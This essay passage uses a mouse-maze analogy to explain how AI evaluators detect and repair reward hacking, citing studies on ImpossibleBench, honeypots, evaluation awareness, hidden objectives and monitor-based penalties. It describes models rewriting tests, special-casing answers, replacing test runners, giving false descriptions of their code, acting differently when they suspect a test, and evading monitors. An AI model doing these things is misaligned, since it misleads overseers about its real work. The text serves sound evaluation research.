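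Outside mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single step is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's action usually has to be estimated from the outcome. An agent that lists the files in a folder may be finding out what it has to work with or looking for the answer. A step grader is also a proxy, and according to *VeriGate* (2026), a system trained directly on the grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader's errors.

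### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can fully verify a mathematical proof written in a proof-checking language such as Lean. The author writes the proof as code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they thought of it. This is like a maze with a sensor on every wall, so that a mouse can only reach the cheese through the passages.

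Even then, someone has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended, because the kernel checks only that the statement follows from its assumptions. A definition may be subtly wrong, or the conditions may be impossible to meet. For example, any claim is true of every prime number divisible by four, because there are no such primes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in one research project run by AI agents, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof.

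This leaves people with far less to read, since a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an AI assistant helped write the Lean code, and the researchers checked that the formal statements matched their original results.

The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, describes bugs that AI agents and other tools found in Lean in 2026. Some let invalid proofs through, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. The paper concludes that automated checking only moves the problem of trust elsewhere. That is partly right, but a measurer can do more about a faulty checker than about an unreliable judge, because the same proof can be run through a second, independently written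 checker. *ProofVMM* (2026) lists such a check among the accepted criteria for an important result, along with checking that the theorem proved matches a trusted statement of it.

### Searching the training data

Transcripts show what a system did but may not show why. Gui, for instance, could only infer that models searched for later versions of the code because training had rewarded them for it. Someone with access to the training tasks could check whether those tasks leaked their answers.

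In 2025 Anthropic tested how much this kind of access helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want it. They first gave it invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and not to reveal its reasons. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just separate habits.

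Four teams who knew none of this had to find out what was wrong with the model.

| Team | Access | How it found the invented documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, its internal workings and training data | Found a pattern of internal activity linked to errors in reward models | 1.5 |
| 2 | The same | Catalogued odd behaviour, then found the same kind of pattern | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without the main tool for studying internal activity | Searched the data for names and terms that had come up in the model's output and training examples | 10 |
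| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find them | More than 70 |

The three teams with training data all worked out the objective. Only one in 10,000 texts in the main data set was a relevant document, so the teams could not have expected to find these documents by reading at random. Team 3 began some of the model's replies with a line in which the model planned what not to mention, and noticed that the model kept referring to reward models. The team could then search for those words. Without that data, Team 4 identified less than 15 per cent of the model's unwanted behaviours. It noticed suspicious signs but couldn't rule out other explanations, such as developers having trained the model directly to behave in these odd ways.

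In practice, Team 3 used only the training data and ordinary access to the model, so the data probably explains why its result differed from Team 4's. But there were only four teams, and they varied in size and background. The experiment may also have been too easy for the teams with data, because they could read the key facts directly in the documents. There would be no such document if a model had gradually learned a habit from thousands of leaky programming tasks. On the other hand, real models may not have been trained to keep their objectives secret, which could make those objectives easier to find. The result is most worrying for evaluators outside AI companies, who often have no more access than Team 4 did.

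### When a review finds nothing

If a system games a share *g* of its passes, a random sample of *n* passes has a (1 − g)ⁿ chance of including no gamed ones. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *g* is about 3/n. A reviewer who reads 300 passes and finds no gaming can be fairly confident that the true share is below 1 per cent, provided they would recognise every case. If they would catch only half of the gamed runs, the limit doubles to 2 per cent.

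Reading the record can't uncover gaming that leaves no trace in it. The Cybench tasks in *Every Model Cheats* come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. A model that saw a published solution in training could produce the flag without searching for anything, and the auditors would have counted this as an honest pass. Checking the training data or testing the model on a new challenge could reveal such a case. The record may also be false if an agent can turn off error messages, as in Lang and colleagues' example, or edit its own log. The measurer should store the record where the agent can't reach it. Even a complete and accurate record covers only the conditions of the test, and some systems behave differently when told they are being tested.

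AISI also warns that reviewing transcripts delays results, and that cheating can sometimes invalidate an evaluation. It checks transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and to its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. Pressure to publish quickly makes the checks harder to do well. Evaluators who can't read every transcript could use AI reviewers to choose which ones people should read, and add a random sample to catch what the AI reviewers miss. If developers use the findings to train the system, it may learn to avoid detection while still taking the shortcut.

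Transcripts are worth keeping even when no one has time to read them. CAISI found its cases in records it had collected for other purposes, using a review tool it built later.

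## Changing the maze and testing again

Gluing the loose panel shut and timing the mice again is the most direct way to find out whether the fast ones are using it. Navigators will still take 40 seconds, but panel-pushers will wander and take 120 because they never learned the passages.

A *probe test* is a changed version of the test on which the intended skill and the shortcut give different results. For example, the researcher could keep choosing which mice to breed by their times with the panel loose, but also time the colony with the panel glued after each round.

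| Round | Average time, panel loose | Average time, panel glued | Navigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111.7 seconds | 112.8 seconds | 9% |
| 1 | 94.5 seconds | 103.0 seconds | 21% |
| 2 | 56.2 seconds | 96.1 seconds | 30% |
| 3 | 24.4 seconds | 105.4 seconds | 18% |
| 4 | 14.8 seconds | 114.6 seconds | 7% |

With the panel glued, navigators take 40 seconds and all other mice take 120, so the average is 120 minus 80 times the navigators' share. After four rounds of breeding, the colony's average time has fallen by 87 per cent in the original maze but risen by 1.8 seconds in the glued one, so the colony navigates no better than it did at the start.

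The glued times are best in round 2 and then get worse, while the ordinary times keep improving. A researcher who ran the probe after every round would know by round 3 that the programme had gone wrong, but waiting until the end to run it would mean finding out only after most of the navigators had been bred out.

Gluing the panel adds 108 seconds to each panel-pusher's time and nothing to the other mice's times, so dividing the difference between the two averages by 108 gives the share of panel-pushers. In round 2 the difference is 39.9 seconds, so the share is 37 per cent.

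A few mice are enough to show this. In round 4, 7 per cent of the colony are navigators, compared with 89 per cent if the panel had been shut from the start. If the researcher runs ten mice from either colony in the glued maze and calls the colony skilled when at least five pass, the chance of a wrong answer is about one in 4,000.

### Naming the rival explanations

Mice that still take 40 seconds after the panel is glued might have memorised the turns of this maze, or they might be following the smell of the cheese. To design a probe, the researcher lists the possible explanations for the score, then looks for a change to the maze that would affect only one of them.

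| Why the mouse is fast | Panel glued shut | Cheese smell spread everywhere | New layout, no loose panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pushes the panel | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| It has memorised the turns | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| It follows the smell | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| It can find its way in new mazes | Fast | Fast | Fast |

Each explanation predicts a different set of results, so we can tell them apart by using all three probes. Mice that follow the smell would pass a test that changed only the layout, even though it looks like the most demanding one.

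A change to the maze can also disturb the mice. Glue has a smell, and a mouse may slow down simply because something seems different. As a control, the researcher puts the same glue on a panel that was never loose and measures how much the mice slow down when no shortcut has been closed.

A better solution is to choose a change that would make the shortcut produce a particular wrong answer, not just a worse score. Curtis did this by shifting the rubber sheet, which made his rats turn one unit early.

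The first run after the change gives the cleanest evidence, because the mouse starts learning the new maze straight away. When the psychologist David Krech put rats in a box with four compartments where no rule worked, they didn't choose at random. A rat might take nearly all the right-hand doors for a while, then the left-hand ones, then the dark ones. A mouse that has learned to push a panel may likewise try something else when it finds the panel shut, and after a few runs it may know the passages well enough to pass the test. By then, the test measures how fast the mouse learns rather than what it knew before the change.

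### The blocked path

In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish reported a probe test that let rats choose among many paths. The rats ran across an open round table, into a walled alley and along a roundabout path to a food box. They did this three times a night for four nights, until they ran the whole way without hesitating. The experimenters then blocked the alley and added new paths fanning out from the table.

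The test was meant to distinguish Tolman's strip maps from comprehensive ones. A rat that knew only the old path would have no reason to choose a new path that pointed at the food, and might prefer the paths nearest the blocked alley. A rat with a comprehensive map should choose a path towards the food.

The rats found the alley blocked, went back to the table and explored a few inches of nearly all the new paths before each ran all the way along one. The most popular path ended about four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. A fair number of rats chose one other path, which led straight towards the side of the room where they had been fed.

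Ritchie then made the test harder. He trained 50 rats to run across the table to a simple T, with the food always in one arm for half of them and in the other arm for the rest. After 20 trials over seven days, he rotated the starting path and the table 180 degrees, so that the rats started from the opposite side of the room, and added the fan of paths. Within seven minutes, 42 of the 50 had chosen a path and run to the end. They tended to head for the correct side of the room, but not the exact spot where the food had been. Recording only success or failure would have hidden this intermediate result.

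These experiments seemed to rule out the strip map but left other explanations open. A lamp had shone along the last stretch of the path to the food box, so the rats could have learned to head for the light. They could also have picked up a habit of turning one way. Young, Greenberg and Paton (1967), in *A reinvestigation of cognitive maps*, tested the second possibility in a similar apparatus without visual cues. At first their rats also favoured the paths on the right, in the general direction of the food. The experimenters then changed the training route to have equal numbers of left and right turns and end with a left turn. After that, the rats showed no tendency to go right.

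Tolman's rats could see the room and the lamp, so this doesn't prove that they were relying on a turning habit. But a habit can evidently produce much the same choices as a map. The blocked path was a good test between the two explanations that interested Tolman, but it couldn't distinguish the map, which he preferred, from a turning habit. That is a reason to reconsider rival explanations even when a test gives the expected result.

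### Time to the platform

In the Morris water maze, which the neuroscientist Richard Morris introduced in 1981, a rat or mouse swims in an open round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. The platform stays in one place while the starting point varies, so the animal can't reach it by repeating the same turns. The usual score is the time the animal takes to reach the platform, which falls as it learns where the platform is.

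The time taken to reach the platform can also fall a long way without the mouse learning where the platform is. Suppose a pool is 120 centimetres across, the platform is 10 centimetres wide with its centre 30 centimetres from the wall, and the mouse swims at 20 centimetres a second.

A mouse that searches at random sweeps a strip about 10 centimetres wide and covers 200 square centimetres a second. The pool's area is about 11,300 square centimetres, so finding the platform takes about 57 seconds on average. A mouse that has learned only how far the platform is from the wall can swim in 30 centimetres and then circle at that distance. A full lap is 188 centimetres, and the mouse needs half a lap on average, so it arrives after about 6 seconds. A mouse that knows where the platform is and swims straight to it takes about 3 seconds.

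| How the mouse searches | Average time to the platform | Time in the platform's quarter of the pool once the platform is gone |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57 seconds | About 25% |
| In a circle at the right distance | 6 seconds | About 25% |
| Straight to the place | 3 seconds | Well above 25% |

The circling mouse has made 94 per cent of the possible improvement without knowing where the platform is. A researcher comparing two groups of mice by time alone could easily mistake it for a mouse that knows the location.

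The last column describes the standard *probe trial*. The experimenter removes the platform and lets the animal swim for a fixed time, often a minute. An animal that knows where the platform was searches around that spot, while one that circles spreads its time evenly over the four quarters of the pool.

The choice of what to count still matters. Some experimenters count how often the animal crosses the exact spot where the platform was. That count is informative only when compared with crossings of the matching spots in the other quarters. In the example, the circling mouse would cross each of the four spots about six times in a minute, so six crossings of the platform's old spot would not be evidence of memory.

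Experimenters can also film the swim and sort the paths by type: along the wall, back and forth across the pool, round in a circle, or directly to the platform. This *swim-path analysis* works on ordinary trials, so it can show when an animal changed how it searched. It also helps with probe trials, where an animal that knows exactly where the platform was may check the spot, find nothing and look elsewhere, which lowers its share of time in the right quarter. Its path in the first few seconds is then a better guide to what it knows than its total time in that quarter over the minute.

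A slow time may also be due to poor eyesight or weak swimming, so researchers usually test the animal with a platform it can see. In 1982 Morris and colleagues tested rats with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. When the platform was removed, these rats showed no preference for the quarter of the pool where it had been, but they could learn to swim to a visible platform. Their difficulty was therefore with remembering the place rather than with swimming.

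### Moving the cheese

Langosco and colleagues ran the same kind of probe test on their simulated mouse by moving the cheese. The mouse ran to the empty corner, but one test with one cheese position isn't enough to conclude that it wanted the corner and had never learned about cheese. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked inside a similar network, trained in mazes with the cheese near the top right corner. In some new mazes it went to the cheese, and in others it went towards the corner, depending on the circumstances. Eleven of the network's internal channels tracked where the cheese was, and by altering them the researchers could partly control where the mouse went.

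A 2025 study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a similar mouse, whose cheese was usually in the top left corner. In one test, they ran the trained mouse in 122 versions of a maze, with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in a different place each time. They used the results to map the cheese positions where the mouse succeeds or fails.

Moving the cheese doesn't always separate the two goals. If the cheese lies on the mouse's way to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner will run into it, and the test won't reveal the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call a maze *non-distinguishing* if every best way of pursuing the wrong goal, such as reaching the corner, is also a best way of pursuing the right one, and *distinguishing* otherwise.

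Ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place when few mazes expose it. Suppose each maze is worth at most 1 point and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average, so if α is 1 per cent, it can still earn 99 per cent of the best possible reward. Training never finds the best behaviour exactly, so suppose it can stop at any behaviour whose average reward is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a mouse that goes to the corner in every maze.

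Their remedy is to build the probe test into training. They define the *regret* of a system in a particular maze as

regret = best possible average reward in that maze − the system's own average reward in it

Ordinary training raises the average reward over a fixed mixture of mazes. In *minimax regret* training, a second program, the adversary, chooses the mazes where the system's regret is largest, and the system is trained to reduce its regret in them. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so the adversary picks mazes where the cheese is elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. In the ideal version, a system that comes within ε of the best result on this measure is within ε of the best reward for any mixture of the available mazes.

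Real training can only approximate this. One method keeps a store of the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. A more advanced method also makes small changes to the stored mazes. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, ordinary training produced mice that went for the corner until about 10 per cent of the training mazes distinguished going for the cheese from going for the corner. The regret-based methods all produced mice that went for the cheese when the share was 1 per cent, and some with even less.

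The results in the other two environments were more mixed. In one, the cheese usually sits on a dish and the wrong goal is the dish. Ordinary training already worked there with a share of 1 per cent. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent was enough in a different game. In the other, the mouse collects keys to open chests and can learn to collect far more keys than it needs. Ordinary training did better than the more advanced method there when the program estimated the best possible reward from the best run so far. High rewards were hard to get by luck in the distinguishing mazes, so the program underestimated the regret in them. When the researchers supplied the exact best reward instead, the more advanced method worked in all three environments at every share above zero that they tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

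The method works only if the training mixture contains distinguishing mazes, or the adversary can make them, and if the reward is correct in those mazes. A measurer may not be able to meet these conditions. Because of the second, minimax regret does nothing about the loose panel. A mouse that finishes in 12 seconds has the best possible score, so its regret is zero, and the adversary has no reason to choose a maze where the panel is shut.

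### Tests that only a cheat can pass

A researcher can also reverse the glued-panel test by blocking the passages and leaving the panel loose, so that only mice that use the panel reach the cheese. In the starting colony, 1 per cent would pass, and after four rounds of breeding, 92 per cent would. With real mice, some navigators that would never use the panel in the ordinary maze could also pass, by pushing at the walls after finding every passage blocked.

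ImpossibleBench works this way. Besides the version with one altered value, Zhong and colleagues made a *conflicting* version. It keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires a different answer, so no straightforward program can pass both. On the conflicting version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

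The models reached these similar rates by different methods. Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful runs and found that the Claude models had mostly rewritten the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 also used less obvious tricks. They wrote programs that recognised a particular test and returned the answer that would pass it, or that counted how often they had been called and changed their answer on the second call. Some returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

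Because honest work can't pass, the benchmark is also a convenient way to find out what makes a model cheat. Zhong and colleagues changed one condition at a time on the conflicting tasks.

| Condition changed | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
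| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions allowed, with feedback | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The loose instructions told the model to write the function and pass all the tests. The strict ones told it to stop and explain if a test was faulty, and not to fit the code to the test. The models' scores on the unaltered tasks did not differ significantly between the two sets of instructions, so a developer comparing only those scores would have had no reason to prefer either. Yet GPT-5 cheated at almost every opportunity under the loose instructions and hardly ever under the strict ones.

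The effects vary by benchmark and model. On SWE-bench, looser instructions raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54 to 66 per cent, and the option to stop reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the OpenAI models. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models also did worse on the honest tasks.

The benchmark can also be used to check the reviewers who read transcripts, because every pass on it involved gaming. In ordinary runs, nobody knows for certain which passes did. AI reviewers caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complicated SWE-bench ones. A reviewer that misses half the cases involving known shortcuts will probably do no better on unknown ones.

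### When the system recognises the probe

A probe test works only if any difference in the system's behavior comes from the change to the maze itself. A mouse doesn't know that a glued panel is an experiment, but an AI system may well guess, and evidence from November 2026 suggests that this can now make a large difference to its behavior.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested two of Anthropic's models on a *honeypot*, a task with a deliberately planted opportunity to cheat. The experiment added one line to the start of the instructions, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57 to 53 per cent.

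The author, peralice, calls the work "very tentative". It took a couple of days and used a single honeypot. The added line was also the one that had seemed most telling in earlier tests. Still, a fall from 34 to 7 per cent is hard to dismiss, and peralice thinks Fable 5.2 may be the first model whose cheating depends on being told about a test.

The figure of 34 per cent then becomes harder to interpret. Some of the runs without the line may have come from a model that had already guessed. If *r* is the share of runs in which it recognises the test, then

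observed rate = r × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − r) × rate when it doesn't

Suppose Fable 5.2 recognised the honeypot half the time without being told, and cheated in 7 per cent of those runs. To reach the overall rate of 34 per cent, it must have cheated in 61 per cent of the other runs. If it never recognised the honeypot, the rate in unrecognised runs is 34 per cent. The experiment doesn't measure how often the model recognised the honeypot (*r*), so the results are consistent with both cases.

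The same model did very well on HoneyBench, a benchmark of honeypots that peralice's group, Goodhart Labs, is still developing. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on average and almost never in most environments, while the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30 per cent. In the runs where it cheated, Fable 5.2 described its solutions falsely, giving slightly different numbers from the ones in the code, and the differences affected what the code did. The descriptions looked innocent, so peralice at first thought even the 10 per cent came from faults in the grading.

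For comparison, peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a task from an ordinary benchmark that had exploitable flaws nobody had planted. The model cheated by doing much of the work outside the timed part of the program and by tailoring the program to the test data. From this limited evidence, peralice judges that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, a low score on HoneyBench is good evidence that a model rarely takes planted bait, but much weaker evidence that it rarely games tests.

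Knowing about a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met an obstacle, such as a warning or a restriction, and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

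When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was in an evaluation, its performance did not change significantly. Telling it the correct purpose of the test, or an incorrect one, changed its performance a lot, in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line said both that the task was a benchmark and that the benchmark measures agent behaviour. A useful follow-up would compare that line with one that mentions only a benchmark and another that says the benchmark measures speed. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so Fable 5.2 may just be more sensitive to tests.

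Developers have begun to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts from a behavioural audit, and an AI judge scored each for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the judge's threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect.

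A measurer can partly check whether a system's recognition of a test is hiding gaming by running every probe with and without a line about testing. If the system games the probe often in both cases, as Fable 5.1 did, recognition probably isn't hiding much. If it games the probe much less with the line, the lower rate describes its behaviour when it knows about the test, and the higher rate may still be an underestimate. If both rates are low, the system may be honest, or it may have recognised the probe as a test both times.

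To resolve that case, the measurer needs a probe that the system doesn't recognise. One way is to hide it in real work. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) planted honeypots in software that Google's safety researchers use, to test for *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers wouldn't want. Google's Gemini models did not scheme unless the prompt encouraged them to, for example by giving them a hidden goal. They also rarely showed signs of suspecting a test, and when they did, it was usually because of the added prompt rather than the surroundings. Good behaviour in these realistic tests is more convincing than good behaviour on an obvious honeypot.

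*AutoHoney*, also from Google DeepMind, describes a way to generate such honeypots automatically, which its researchers tried in four production codebases. They gave models goals that conflicted with the task, some as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils, and saw substantial scheming. Models that recognised the test usually schemed less, but some recognised it and schemed anyway. Signs that a model recognised a probe are therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but not enough to dismiss a bad one.

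## Repairing the measure after gaming is found

Once film or a glued panel shows that mice are gaming the timed score, the researcher can change the maze, the score, the amount of breeding, or the mice themselves.

| Remedy | In the maze | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Close the weak point | Nail the panel shut | The optimiser finds another weak point |
| Forbid the shortcut | Impossible, since a mouse can't follow a rule | Training wears the instruction down |
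| Penalise gaming when caught | Add seconds to runs through the wall | The optimiser favours gaming that escapes notice |
| Reward steps as well as results | Give credit for each junction | The system repeats the steps that pay |
| Add a second measure | Count wrong turns too | The same shortcut improves both scores |
| Stop optimising earlier | Stop breeding at round two | The score doesn't show when to stop |
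| Train the system not to game | Breed only from mice filmed in the passages | The system games where nobody is looking |

### Closing the weak point

Nailing the panel shut is usually the best first step, because the shortcut then stops working whether or not anyone is watching. But it doesn't repair a colony that has already changed. By round 4 only 7 per cent of the mice are navigators. With the panel shut they are three times as fast as the others, so further breeding raises their share to 18, 39, 66 and 85 per cent over the next four rounds. The researcher has lost about four rounds of progress. If the navigators had died out, there would be no skill left to select.

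A repair can also lead the optimiser to exploit a new weakness. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two openly available language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on programming tasks with exploitable tests. They designed one set of tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them. The tests had in common only that each ran a command that signalled success by returning 0. Both models still found a universal exploit, which was to replace the program that runs the commands with a dummy that always returns 0.

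Blocking that replacement would not fix the underlying fault, which is that the tests rely on software the model can change. If a second exploit has the same cause as the first, the designer should move the grading out of the system's reach instead of adding another patch.

### Forbidding the shortcut

An instruction against cheating is easy to add, and Kouremetis and colleagues report in *Every Model Cheats* that the strictest wording cut attempts to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent of runs. But eight of the 22 models still got some passes by cheating under that wording, and instructions increased cheating in four models. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, so a reviewer who looked only for searches would have overestimated the improvement.

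Instructions seem to work less well during training. Yudelson and Ivanov took a model that already gamed its tasks and added a prompt calling such behaviour unsafe and unacceptable. Gaming fell briefly and then rose again, and the model never mentioned the prompt in its transcripts. The policy-gradient formula probably explains this: if the reward doesn't depend on obeying the instruction, each time the model passes by disobeying, it becomes more likely to disobey again. Forbidding the shortcut is therefore more useful for testing a finished system than for training one.

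### Penalising gaming when the camera catches it

In the maze, the researcher could film every run and add *P* seconds whenever the camera catches a mouse going through the wall. If the camera catches a share *q* of these runs, a panel-pusher's average time is 12 + qP. The panel saves 28 seconds over honest navigation, so the advantage disappears when

12 + qP > 40, or P > 28/q

The penalty must exceed 28/0.2 = 140 seconds if the camera catches one use in five, and 560 seconds if it catches one in twenty.

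False alarms raise the penalty needed. If the camera also wrongly flags a share *f* of navigators' runs, the condition becomes P > 28/(q − f). With *q* at 20 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, the penalty must exceed 187 seconds. No penalty is large enough if the camera flags navigators' runs as often as gamed ones.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher judges each mouse by its average over many runs. On any single run, four out of five panel-pushers still record 12 seconds and look like the best mice in the colony.

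A panel-pusher that learns from its own runs doesn't know the passages and would take 120 seconds without the panel, so the panel saves it 108 seconds. The penalty would have to exceed 540 seconds before wandering became faster. A penalty between 140 and 540 seconds favours navigators in breeding but gives an individual panel-pusher no immediate reason to change.

The same comparison matters for AI systems. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the function that runs the tests. They penalised it when a *monitor*, a program that checks for gaming, flagged an answer. With a simulated monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, gaming earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earned about 1.25. The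 figure for honest attempts is based on the model solving about 35 per cent of the problems honestly. On harder problems, honest attempts would earn less, and gaming might again earn more. This fits their finding that including easier problems in training can reduce gaming.

### Selecting for mice that the camera misses

So far, the camera has been equally likely to catch any mouse that pushes through the panel. Now suppose that one in ten of these mice moves in a way the camera usually misses, so the camera catches only 5 per cent of that mouse's runs through the panel. The researcher thinks the camera catches about one run in five, and sets the penalty at 200 seconds to be safe.

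An ordinary panel-pusher now averages 12 + 0.2 × 200 = 52 seconds, which is slower than a navigator. One that the camera usually misses averages 12 + 0.05 × 200 = 22 seconds, which is much faster. If the mice again leave offspring in proportion to their speed, calculated from these average times, the colony changes as follows.

| Round | Navigators | All panel-pushers | Share of panel runs the camera catches | Caught runs as a share of all runs |
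|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 18.5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 45% | 4% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 78% | 12% | 8% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 70% | 29% | 6% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 43% | 57% | 5% | 2.9% |

The penalty is still well worth having, because navigators reach 78 per cent of the colony with it, compared with a peak of 30 per cent without it. But breeding also selects for mice that the camera misses. By round 8, more than half of all runs go through the panel while the camera catches fewer than three runs in a hundred, so a researcher who relied on the camera would think gaming was rare.

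Wong and colleagues saw something similar with two realistic monitors: a language model that read the answers, and a probe, which is a small program that reads the trained model's internal activity. Most training runs still ended in gaming with a penalty from either monitor. With the language model, the gamed answers changed in ways that suited the monitor. For example, the share with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 per cent, and such explanations made the monitor slightly more likely to miss the gaming. With the probe, the trained model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes, and later its internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score.

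Simulated monitors that made their mistakes at random did better, even at 70 per cent accuracy, because their errors had no pattern for the model to learn. A measurer can get the same advantage by choosing runs at random and checking them thoroughly, so that every kind of run is equally likely to be examined. Monitors that read a system's written reasoning carry an additional risk. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a system trained against such a monitor can keep gaming the measure while hiding that it is doing so.

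Catching a cheat may also fail to stop other systems from cheating if they have already seen it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, as did 34 per cent of those that saw one an AI reviewer had rejected. The behaviour carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen only an empty record. A team that rejects a gamed solution should therefore also remove it from the shared record.

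### Rewarding steps and adding a second measure

With a sensor at each junction, the researcher could give credit for progress through the passages, which a mouse that pushed through a panel would not earn. But a mouse could then collect credit by running back and forth through one junction, much as the CoastRunners boat circled to hit targets. Counting each junction only once would prevent this. Rewarding individual steps works best where someone can check each step on its own, as in mathematics.

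A second measure helps only if the shortcut doesn't improve it too. A mouse that pushes through a loose panel makes no wrong turns, so adding a count of wrong turns to the timing would give it the best possible result on both measures. Timing the mouse with the panel glued in place would be far more informative.

How the measurer combines the measures also matters. In another task, Wong and colleagues rewarded a model for the number of facts in its short biographies, the proportion that were true and the quality of the writing. The model could still game this score by adding many facts, even if that made the biography less accurate. If each fact earns 0.1 points and the proportion of true facts earns up to 1, a biography with ten true facts scores 2.0. Adding ten invented facts halves the proportion that are true but raises the score to 2.5. Requiring a minimum on each measure would prevent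 this, because extra facts couldn't make up for false ones.

Every measure that affects the reward becomes a target, so the measurer should keep at least one test, such as the glued maze, out of selection and use it only as a check.

### Stopping earlier

In the maze example, round two was the best time to stop, but the researcher could tell this only from the glued maze. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule likewise needs an estimate of how far the proxy differs from the true goal.

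*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which researchers can always check the true result. A language model has to combine some numbers to reach a target. It can edit both the problem file and the test file, so instead of solving the arithmetic, it can change the target to something easy or make the test accept anything. When models learned to game the task, their real performance stalled or fell, so a developer who could see the true result would know when to stop. For most useful tasks, the true result is much harder to find.

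*SimHack* (2026) describes a way to predict, before training starts, when detectable gaming will appear. Its median error over 33 training set-ups was 11.3 per cent, so if gaming began at step 200, a typical prediction would be off by about 23 steps. The researchers used the predictions to order the training problems and identify risky ones. In later training runs, gaming started 96.6 per cent later, or after nearly twice as much training.

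They also found that moving from easy problems to hard ones made gaming worse. This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' advice to include easier problems, because a schedule that drops the easy problems leaves the model training only on those where honest attempts most often fail. Mixing easy and hard problems might avoid this. Delaying the onset of gaming gives the system more time to learn honestly, but the weak point in the measure remains, so the developer still has to stop training before gaming starts.

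### Training the system not to game

Developers can also try to change what the system learns, for example by removing gamed examples from its training data. A common way to filter training data is to keep only the solutions that pass the test, but cheats can pass too. Khalifa and colleagues applied this filter to about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, and about 1.2 per cent of the solutions they kept were cheats.

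They then trained models to imitate this collection. Several models that had not learned to game the task through reinforcement learning alone now gamed it, one of them in more than 96 per cent of its final attempts. Filtering the collection by the true result would have removed the examples that gamed the task.

*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests training a new model to imitate an existing one on tasks without known exploits. Imitation needs far fewer examples than reinforcement learning, so a developer can check each one more carefully. The results from *Countdown-Code* suggest that this checking is essential, because the new model may copy the old one's cheating.

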